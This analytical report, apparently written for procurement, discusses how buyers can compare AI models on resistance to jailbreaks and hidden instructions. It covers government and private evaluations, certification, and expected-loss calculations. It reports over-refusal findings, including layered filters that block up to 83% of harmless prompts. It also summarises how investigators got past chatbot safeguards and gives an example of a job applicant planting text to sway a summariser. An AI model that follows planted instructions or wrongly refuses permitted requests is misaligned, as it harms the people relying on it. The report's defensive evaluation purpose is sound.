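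Trusted partners may gain more, because they can run their own attacks on a model before most customers have it. But a company can't easily find out whether it qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the government for having no published criteria for choosing partners.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework setting out how developers will give the government access. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to American models, and customers everywhere could lose the fixes that result from the institute's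 testing.

The order also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats, which could help buyers more directly. If agencies used it to warn companies about a newly discovered weakness in a particular model or agent, customers could restrict the product until the developer fixed it. However, the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear how the government will pay for the clearinghouse.

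A government assessment can affect buyers who never see the evidence behind it. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 after the White House intervened. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter explained that officials feared users could get past the model's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Few specifics were public, so customers could tell that the government considered the weakness serious, but not whether a competitor's model had the same one. They also learned that a jailbreak can make a product unavailable at short notice, even to customers who never misused it.

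Another NIST project, the AI Technology Evaluation announced in July, may prove more useful. It will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Keeping the test data private makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. This would also improve a test of hidden instructions, if NIST included one. But a private set of attacks would still be a static benchmark, so it could not replace an adaptive test.

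### When a government buyer saw the results

The US military is a rare example of a buyer using an independent assessment to distinguish between named models. In November 2024 the National Security Agency carried out a classified review of several language models. According to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, people familiar with the review said that the reviewers found security concerns with xAI's Grok that they did not find with other models, including Claude. The findings deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

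This is some evidence that buyers will act on independent security findings if they can see them. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because "security concerns" could mean many things, such as how the company handles data. The review also did not settle the matter for the whole department, since a Pentagon spokesman later said the department looked forward to adding Grok to its official AI platform, GenAI.mil. A hospital or bank choosing between the same models could not have read the review.

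### The Government Accountability Office's test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes and other matters for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO, 2026), released on 18 November, it reports that all four produced information that could help someone plan a serious attack, each in less than 12 hours. The products' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. After checking the plans with experts and its own research, GAO judged them feasible. The information was not new, but the chatbots assembled it much faster than a person could have done alone.

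GAO named the four products but reported their results under the labels Platforms A to D. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators randomly assigned each product to one of two scenarios, involving explosives or the electricity grid, and ran each test once. GAO redacted specific results to prevent misuse but shared its findings with the developers that asked for them.

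Even if the products had been named, the test would have been a poor basis for choosing between the four. Two were tested on one scenario and two on the other, so a difference between them might only mean that one scenario was harder. One success in one test is also compatible with almost any underlying success rate. The four results are more informative together. If investigators with this much time succeeded less than 47% of the time on average across the four products, the chance of success in all four tests would be below 5% (0.47^4 is just under 0.05). So these techniques probably worked about half the time or more, and a buyer should not count on any of the four products to stop a patient user.

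The covert approach has a big advantage over UK AISI's because the developers had no chance to prepare, and the investigators met the account suspensions and filters that a real attacker would have met. Its disadvantage is that the tests were seven months old when the public heard about them, and all four companies told GAO that they had since improved their models and safeguards.

The table sets out how far a buyer could use each of these government assessments to choose a model for its robustness.

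| Assessment | Results matched to named models? | What it measured | Use in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's safeguard tests | No | Expert effort to find a universal jailbreak | Suggests what to ask suppliers |
| CAISI's DeepSeek comparison, 2025 | Yes | Hijacking and jailbreaks, among other things | Direct, but the models are now old |
| Kimi K3 assessment, 2026 | Yes | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Indicates the damage a hijacked agent could do |
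| Tests under the executive order | Classified | Cyber capability | None for ordinary buyers |
| NSA's review, 2024 | Yes, but classified | Security concerns | For officials who can see it |
| GAO's covert test, 2026 | No | Whether investigators could get past safeguards | A warning about all four products |

### Private evaluators and who pays them

Private evaluators are more willing to name models. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports a test in which eight of ten chatbots assisted teenagers in planning attacks, and singles out Meta AI and Perplexity. A school could act on that result, whereas it could do little with GAO's Platform B. But private evaluators need money and access to the models, and developers can supply both.

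Evaluators can work closely with the developers whose models they test. Developers have sponsored Gray Swan's Arena, for example, and they commission tests from the firm. That doesn't mean Gray Swan softens its findings, and the 91% attack success rate against Opus 5 is unflattering to Anthropic. The greater risk is that a developer could leave a less favourable test by the same firm out of its system card, and customers couldn't tell.

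Unlike developers, security companies such as F5, Cisco and PromptArmor benefit when models look vulnerable. This makes their work a useful check on developers, but they may exaggerate how vulnerable every model is. They have less reason to favour one developer over another, so a buyer can trust their rankings more than their overall warnings, unless they rank developers who are also their customers or partners.

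Evaluators who take no money from developers still rely on them for access. METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced models, says AI companies don't pay it for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. When it published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR said this was not the case for the other reports on its website. Readers can allow for OpenAI's influence because METR disclosed these terms, but they couldn't do so if an evaluator accepted the same terms without saying so.

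A developer can also influence a test by setting conditions on access. Anthropic, for example, requires external evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on. Evaluators can avoid such conditions by testing models whose weights anyone can download, as FAR.AI did with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The most independent evidence therefore tends to concern open-weight models. Buyers may see more published failures for these models partly because they are easier to study. But UK AISI finds that they are also harder to protect against misuse, partly because the developer can no longer patch a jailbreak once the weights are released.

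A buyer that wants to rely on a private evaluation should ask who paid for it, which model version and safeguards the evaluator tested, and whether the developer could delay, edit or block the report. It should also ask whether the evaluator left any other tests of the same model unpublished. An evaluator that answers these questions openly may still be wrong, but the buyer will know the likely direction of any bias.

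### The dispute over publication

The main argument for secrecy is that attackers read public reports too. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Wall Street Journal's sources linked the order CAISI received to growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. An evaluator, like a vendor, can avoid much of this risk by publishing results without the text of the attacks.

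A ranking could still help criminals find the weakest model. This risk is real but probably small, because criminals can easily look for weak models themselves. UK AISI's expert needed only ten minutes to break one leading system with a public jailbreak. Most buyers don't have such an expert, so they would gain more from the ranking than attackers would. An evaluator could also give developers a fixed period to fix a weakness before publishing, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.

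Developers have their own reason for wanting confidentiality. They share prototypes and internal tools voluntarily, and might stop if an institute used them to show that a rival's product was safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency or include every leading developer. If NIST could get that access only by agreeing to confidentiality, the agreement may have been worthwhile, since the access let testers find weaknesses before customers were exposed to them.

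An institute can cooperate privately with developers and also publish comparisons of their models. It could keep its work on unreleased models confidential, and separately buy the finished products and test them through ordinary accounts, as GAO did. A developer that disliked the public comparisons could not prevent them by withdrawing from the confidential work. It might still retaliate by cooperating less, so the institute would be in a stronger position if different staff, or a different body, ran the comparisons.

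Politics is harder to keep out of evaluations. As with the DeepSeek comparison, American officials have more reason to publish unflattering results about Chinese models than about American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that the security properties of these models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is a good reason for expert testing, since a company's own 300 attacks might never set off a hidden trigger, for example. But the same reasoning applies to any model whose training the buyer can't inspect, including an American one.

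Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, and starts with testing instead. Such tests would be much more informative for a buyer if they covered American models under the same conditions. A 5% failure rate under attack would be a reason to avoid a Chinese model if the American alternative failed 1% of the time, but a reason to choose it if the alternative failed 10% of the time.

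The institute could guard against selective publication by committing in advance to test every model above a certain level of use, on fixed dates, and to publish all the results in the same format. Officials could still cancel the programme, but they could not quietly drop a single embarrassing result, because readers would notice that a model was missing.

### Outside assessors, certificates and shared tests

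Under the executive order, the NSA's director both helps set the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors in the classified testing. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from developers. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, which would limit the added cost and delay.

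This would deal with the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay for their own tests. It would not by itself inform buyers, because the tests would still measure cyber capability and the results would still be secret. But the government could ask the same centres to run a second, public set of tests on resistance to hijacking. The centres might be better placed to do this than CAISSI while its relationship with the White House remains unsettled. They also depend on the government for funding, though.

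Certification would be simpler for buyers, who could look for a mark instead of reading a system card. The federation compares its proposal to FedRAMP, in which outside assessors examine a service and government officials make the final decision. The Associated Press draws a comparison with cars, which US government researchers crash into walls before publishing the results. Crash tests work well partly because every car hits the same kind of wall and the cars on sale closely match the one tested. People who attack models, however, keep improving their methods, and a provider can change its model overnight.

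Pass marks are also unreliable when the test is small. Suppose a certificate requires that 100 independent attacks all fail. A model that succumbs to 2% of attacks would pass 13% of the time (0.98^100), while a much better one that succumbs to 0.5% would fail 39% of the time. If the weaker model's developer could resubmit it and each test used new attacks, it would have a 51% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A certificate would be more informative if it gave the measured rate with its margin of error, listed every attempt at certification, and expired when the provider changed the model or its filters.

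Certificates could also make buyers careless. A company might see a certificate and let its assistant send payments, even though the assessors had tested an assistant that could only read documents. To prevent this, the certificate would have to state which tools the tested assistant had and which attackers it faced. A certificate with that much detail would be much like a short test report, which is probably what buyers need.

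Public bodies could start sharing such reports without waiting for a certification scheme. Suppose 20 agencies each planned to spend $15,000 on testing the same email assistant. A single $60,000 test, paid for jointly, would involve four times the effort of each planned test and cost a fifth of the $300,000 they would have spent in total. The United States already has some of the arrangements this would need. GSA's contract clause lets the government run its own tests on the AI systems it buys and, according to NIST, CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with GSA to support AI evaluation.

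CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds tools for analysing data and models without their owners handing them over. Such tools could let an outside assessor test a model its developer wants to keep secret, or let agencies pool results without showing each other their files. Agencies would still need to describe their set-ups to one another in some detail. An agency whose assistant can email the public could not rely on another agency's test of the same model with email switched off, and might have to pay for the email tests itself.

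## Weighing robustness against capability and cost

A buyer with a trustworthy test report on every candidate may still not know which to choose, because the most robust model may cost more, complete fewer tasks or refuse more harmless requests. Whether its robustness is worth these drawbacks depends on how much damage a successful attack would do, which some common ways of comparing bids leave out.

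### Three rules that pick different models

A buyer can set a minimum standard for robustness, rejecting any model that attackers hijack too often and choosing the most capable of the rest. It can instead add up weighted points for each model's capability, price and robustness. Or it can use robustness as a tie-breaker, comparing attack success rates only when the best models are about equally capable.

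Suppose a company is choosing among four models for an email agent (all figures are invented). Its minimum standard is an attack success rate of at most 1%. In its weighted score, task completion counts for 50%, price for 30% and robustness for 20%. Its tie-breaker applies to models within two percentage points of the most capable one.

| Model | Tasks completed | Price per 1,000 tasks | Attack success rate | Rule that picks it |
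|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | $100 | 6% | Ability alone |
| B | 93% | $100 | 3% | Tie-breaker |
| C | 82% | $100 | 0.5% | Minimum standard |
| D | 88% | $40 | 8.5% | Weighted score |

For the weighted score, the company gives each model a point for every percentage point of tasks completed and of attacks resisted. The cheapest model gets 100 points for price, and a model that costs twice as much would get 50. After weighting, D scores 92.3 and its nearest rival, B, scores 77.9. Attackers hijack D 17 times as often as C, but their robustness scores are 91.5 and 99.5, a difference worth only 1.6 points after weighting. D's low price is worth 18 points. Buyers can underestimate the gap in the same way when a developer publishes a robustness score instead of an attack success rate, because 91.5% and 99.5% look much closer than 8.5% and 0.5%.

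The company could rescale the robustness scores so that the most robust model gets 100 points, the least robust gets 0, and the others fall proportionally in between. D would then get 0 for robustness and still win, with 74 points to C's 73. Giving robustness more weight would change this result, but the company has no obvious way to choose the right weight. Any fixed set of weights also gives security the same weight whether the agent reads ten emails from strangers a year or ten million.

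A minimum standard prevents the company from choosing a model with a serious weakness because it is cheap, but the standard is crude. A model at 0.9% passes and one at 1.1% fails, although the company would need thousands of attempts to tell them apart. Here the standard also commits the company to a model whose task completion rate is 12 percentage points lower than A's, whether or not the extra security is worth that loss. If the company raised the limit to 3%, it would choose B.

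A buyer that uses robustness only as a tie-breaker gives up little but may also gain little protection. If B completed 91% of tasks instead of 93%, the company would choose A for its three-point lead, even though attackers hijack A twice as often as B.

### When the more robust model pays for itself

A company can avoid arbitrary weights by estimating its financial losses from attacks. Suppose an agent reads 1,000,000 outside documents a year, 1 in 100,000 carries an attack, and each successful attack costs the company $200,000. The agent would encounter ten attacks a year. The expected annual loss would be $10,000 at a 0.5% success rate, the lowest in the Arena, and $170,000 at 8.5%, the highest. The company should be willing to pay up to $160,000 more a year, or 16 cents per document, for the more robust model.

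If system-level controls stop 90% of the successful attacks, the expected losses fall to $1,000 and $17,000, and the gap shrinks from $160,000 to $16,000. If the more robust model costs $50,000 a year more, it is worth the extra money only without those controls.

The choice also flips with the attack rate, as the next table shows for the same $50,000 difference in price.

| Documents carrying an attack | Gap without controls | Better choice | Gap with controls | Better choice |
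|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $16,000 | Cheaper model | $1,600 | Cheaper model |
| 1 in 100,000 | $160,000 | More robust model | $16,000 | Cheaper model |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,600,000 | More robust model | $160,000 | More robust model |

The break-even point is about three attacks a year (1 document in 320,000) without controls and about 31 a year (1 in 32,000) with them.

Capability can outweigh robustness in the same way. Suppose the two models cost the same, each document involves one task, and each task the agent fails costs $4 in staff time to finish. Each percentage point in the completion rate is then worth $40,000 a year. Without controls, the company should prefer the more robust model unless that model's completion rate is at least four points lower. With controls, a shortfall of 0.4 points would cancel the model's advantage, and few companies could measure a difference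 that small.

Losses could vary widely around these averages. With ten attacks a year and no controls, the company has a 5% chance of losing at least $200,000 in a given year with the more robust model and a 59% chance with the other. A firm that would go bankrupt from such a loss has good reason to pay more for protection than the expected-loss figure. The calculation's accuracy also depends on the attack rate, which a company can estimate roughly by checking a sample of incoming documents for planted instructions, though it will miss the best-hidden ones.

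### What insurers have paid for

Insurance claims so far show very few losses from attacks on companies' own models. The cyber insurer Resilience reported no losses from prompt injection, model exploitation or misuse of agents in the first half of 2026 (*2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report*, 2026). Its data comes from medium-sized and large companies with average annual revenue of about $2 billion. Fraudulent messages, voices or requests that people believed accounted for 85.3% of losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier.

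The risk could be real even if an insurer has seen no losses. If none of an insurer's 1,000 independent policies had such a loss in six months, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% per policy over that period. Claims with a loss cost Resilience about $470,000 on average. If hijackings cost the same, the average policyholder's expected loss would be at most about $2,800 a year. That is far below the $170,000 in the example, but the average includes companies whose agents never read a stranger's email. A company whose agents read a million documents a year could face a much higher risk.

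Insurers may also record a hijacking under another name. Allianz, one of the largest insurers, says that claims data would not put AI among its top 20 causes of loss. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many AI losses are recorded under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and that most insurers are not yet equipped to track them. If an agent sent an invoice to a thief, the insurer might record it as a data breach. Allianz's *AI Risk* adds that losses have historically lagged behind adoption. Insurers profit when companies worry about new risks, but the delay is plausible because many companies have only recently given agents access to email and payments.

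However, many of the losses that Allianz attributes to AI have nothing to do with adversarial robustness. Its largest examples are a truck crash involving a driver-assistance system and lawsuits over executives' exaggerated claims about AI, which could each cost the industry about $100 million. Hinton also cites the engineering firm Arup, which lost £20 million in 2024 after a deepfake video call deceived an employee. Choosing a more robust model would not have protected Arup, because the criminals chose the AI that made the video.

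For now, the claims suggest that some companies would get more security by spending the extra $50,000 elsewhere. In one case from Resilience's report, criminals cloned a chief executive's voice and persuaded the finance chief to wire money, which Resilience later recovered. Calling the real chief executive on a known number would have prevented the transfer at almost no cost.

### The Binance theft

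In the largest known theft involving a company's own AI tool, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports Binance's account of the theft. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had learned who worked on the team. In September they invited another engineer to a fake job interview and got him to download malicious code onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet engineers. One of those machines held a credential for deploying software, which the attackers used nine days later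 to run a script that emptied the wallets.

A more robust model might not have helped. The published accounts do not explain how the attackers used the AI tool, but the attackers already controlled an engineer's computer. If they gave the tool orders while posing as that engineer, its legitimate user, resistance to instructions hidden in documents would have made no difference. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests might have rejected an openly malicious order, but installing software on a colleague's machine can be ordinary work for an engineering tool. If the attackers instead planted text for the tool to read while it was working for the other two engineers, a model that ignored such text could have blocked that method, though the attackers would still have had access to the first engineer's computer and time to look for another.

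The case for tighter permissions is stronger. An AI tool that could not affect the wallet engineers' computers would have been much less useful to the attackers, whichever model it ran on. After the theft, Binance rebuilt the tool along with its access controls. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, said that the other steps, including the abuse of an over-broad deployment permission, were classic ones and that "none of it required a model."

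Buyers should therefore treat the $6.3 billion theft mainly as evidence of how much an attacker can gain from a tool with wide access, not as a measure of the loss from choosing a weak model. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance froze about $2.85 billion after it detected the theft, but attackers were still moving money nearly four hours after they began. A limit on how much the wallets could send without further approval would have reduced the loss however the attackers got in.

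### What robustness costs

Training a model to refuse more can make it harder to misuse, but it may then refuse harmless requests too. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites an earlier study of 32 models in which the safer models generally refused more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A rank correlation doesn't show how many more they refused. The finding is also little evidence about resistance to hijacking, because an agent can ignore an instruction hidden in an email and still do everything its user asked.

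Measured refusal rates for harmless requests depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models consistently refused 0.4 to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set of harmless questions with alarming wording. On FalseReject, a newer and harder set, they refused 15.2 to 45.2%. Neither range can be applied to a buyer's customers as a whole, because test designers pick questions that are unusually likely to cause a refusal.

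Filters may also cause wrongful refusals. On another hard set of harmless prompts, a classifier blocked 17.4% of those sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier caused nearly three-quarters of these wrongful refusals. A buyer who found them unacceptable could ask whether the model is available with a different filter before switching to one that is easier to attack.

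Stacking defences can stop a product from answering many harmless requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences on 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones. The undefended model failed to answer 8% of them. Adding a prompt that encouraged refusals raised this to 39% without blocking any attacks, and one full stack of defences raised it to 83%. The prompts were difficult, but a buyer who adds every available filter without testing ordinary requests could end up with a product that fails to answer many of them and is only slightly more secure.

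Other defences lead to very few wrongful refusals. *SkillShield* (2026) added security instructions to coding agents and gave them 731 harmless programming tasks. When the instructions named specific dangerous commands, the agents refused only 0.11 to 0.14% of the tasks on average. But broader rules, drawn from past failures, led one model to refuse 16.3% in one set-up. The study counted refusals rather than finished work, so the agents may have lost some ability in other ways. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found such a loss when steering a model's internal workings while it answered. Its main method left scores on general knowledge and mathematics almost unchanged, but lowered those on coding and tool use and raised wrongful refusals by 10 to 18 points. A buyer of an agent should therefore test its tool use with the defence switched on, since a test of general knowledge could miss the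 damage.

*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the same defence could cause many wrongful refusals with one model and few with another. Buyers therefore can't predict how a model and a defence will perform together from the model's published score and the defence's published rate of wrongful refusals, and need to test the combination.

Controls outside the model also take time and money, which the expected-loss example did not include. If each document takes 2,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, processing a million documents a year would cost $24,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices. CaMeL, the design that separates planning from untrusted text, used nearly three times as many tokens on typical test tasks, which would add about $43,000 a year. If it stopped 90% of successful attacks, it would prevent $153,000 in annual losses with the less robust model but only $9,000 with the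 more robust one. A robust model can therefore save money by letting the buyer use lighter controls, as long as the losses at stake are modest.

Some controls also delay responses far more than others. In a chat window, DRIFT would lengthen a four-second reply to 29 seconds, while Progent would add less than a second.

### An internal summariser

A company that uses a model only to summarise its own trusted files faces little risk from prompt injection or jailbreaking. Outsiders cannot plant instructions in the files, and employees gain little by jailbreaking a tool that only summarises documents they can already read. The company should choose on accuracy and cost, and use robustness as a tie-breaker. Wrongful refusals may harm it more than attacks do, for example if the model won't summarise a harassment complaint or a report on a chemical spill.

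The company needs to check that the files are trusted. Job applications, suppliers' contracts and transcripts of customer calls all contain outsiders' words, even when they sit in an internal folder. If the summariser reads these, it should be unable to send anything out. Robustness also matters more in this case, because a planted instruction could still distort the summary. For example, a job applicant might hide text telling the model to describe the application as outstanding, and no limit on the model's permissions would prevent that.

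### A customer chatbot

The main threat to a public chatbot is a jailbreak, because its users are strangers. Hidden instructions are also a threat if the chatbot reads web pages or uploaded files. The company should set a minimum standard for the few kinds of output it could not tolerate, test models against it over several turns of conversation, and then choose by service and cost among those that pass.

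A company may have to answer for what its chatbot says. The insurer Chubb warns in a guide for risk managers that a business may be held responsible for harmful output even when the AI vendor contributed to the failure. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that a judge made Air Canada honour a discount its chatbot had invented. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, though, and a customer who tricked one into offering a discount would probably have a weaker case.

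Honest customers far outnumber attackers, so wrongful refusals matter more here. Suppose a chatbot handles 500,000 conversations a year, and 1 in 100 contains wording that might trigger a refusal from a cautious model. If a stricter model's wrongful refusal rate on those 5,000 conversations is ten percentage points higher, it would wrongly refuse 500 more customers. If each then called a staffed phone line at a cost of $6, the company would pay $3,000 a year, a reasonable price for avoiding one embarrassing news story. If the rate were ten points higher across all conversations, the cost would be $300,000, and the company should look for another way to protect itself.

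### An agent that reads email and moves money

Indirect prompt injection is the greatest danger to an agent that reads outside email and can make payments, because any stranger can send it instructions and profit if it follows them. The buyer should set a minimum standard for resistance to this threat and measure it with an adaptive test of the whole product. The buyer should then compare expected losses among the models that pass.

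Limiting payments may reduce the expected loss more than changing the model. If the company in the example capped each attack's proceeds at $5,000, the difference in expected loss between the two models would fall from $160,000 a year to $4,000. The cap would have to cover the day's total as well as single payments, or an attacker could make many small ones. It would not limit the damage from leaked data, so robustness still matters for an agent that can read confidential files.

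Some products leave such limits to the customer. In August 2026 Binance launched a service that lets agents such as ChatGPT and Claude trade on users' accounts. According to an automated summary in the OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), the service had no built-in loss limit, though users could set limits on a separate subaccount. A user who gives an agent such a subaccount should put in only as much as they can afford to lose, even if the agent runs on the most robust model available.

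Human approval of payments helps, but a hijacked agent can write the request that a person approves. Resilience's figures show how easily a convincing message can deceive people. The person approving a payment to a new account should therefore confirm the bank details by calling the supplier on a known number, instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer who wrote about the Binance theft for the Korean news site iNews24, recommends separating permission to draft from permission to send, and permission to view from permission to change. An agent might prepare a hundred payments overnight for a person to release in the morning. The company would lose some speed but keep most of the labour saving, and it could accept a somewhat higher attack success rate to get a more capable model.

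### Harm to people outside the purchase

A buyer that counts only its own losses will buy too little robustness. Suppose each successful attack in the example costs the buyer $200,000 and costs other people, such as customers whose data the agent leaks, another $600,000. With controls in place, the more robust model still saves the buyer only $16,000 a year, so the buyer would choose the cheaper model rather than pay $50,000 more. That choice would leave the public worse off, because the more robust model saves everyone together $64,000 a year, which is more than the extra price.

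Liability can bring the buyer's interests closer to the public's. Lee argues that under Korean data protection law, a company keeps its own legal duties even if a contract makes the AI vendor responsible. Binance said it would repay all customers whose funds the thieves had taken, so much of that loss fell on the company that could have prevented it. But Binance will not have to pay for any harm the thieves do with the money.

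Liability works less well for jailbreaks. A victim who types a password into a fake bank page has almost no way to find out which company's chatbot wrote the page. The company could also reasonably argue that a more robust chatbot would have done little to protect the victim, since the criminal could have used another model or downloaded one with weak safeguards. This is a good reason to give the harm less weight, especially for text that many models will write. The argument is much weaker for hijacking, because an attacker who wants a particular company's customer records can't get them from another company's assistant.

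Buyers can also create a shared risk by all choosing the same model. Hinton quotes Michael Bruch of Allianz as warning that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue". Even if the most robust model is the best choice for each company, one new attack on it could affect thousands of them at once. That doesn't mean a company should buy a weaker model, but governments have more reason to keep a second model ready that meets the same minimum standard, because they buy for many agencies and bear some of the harm when attacks spread.
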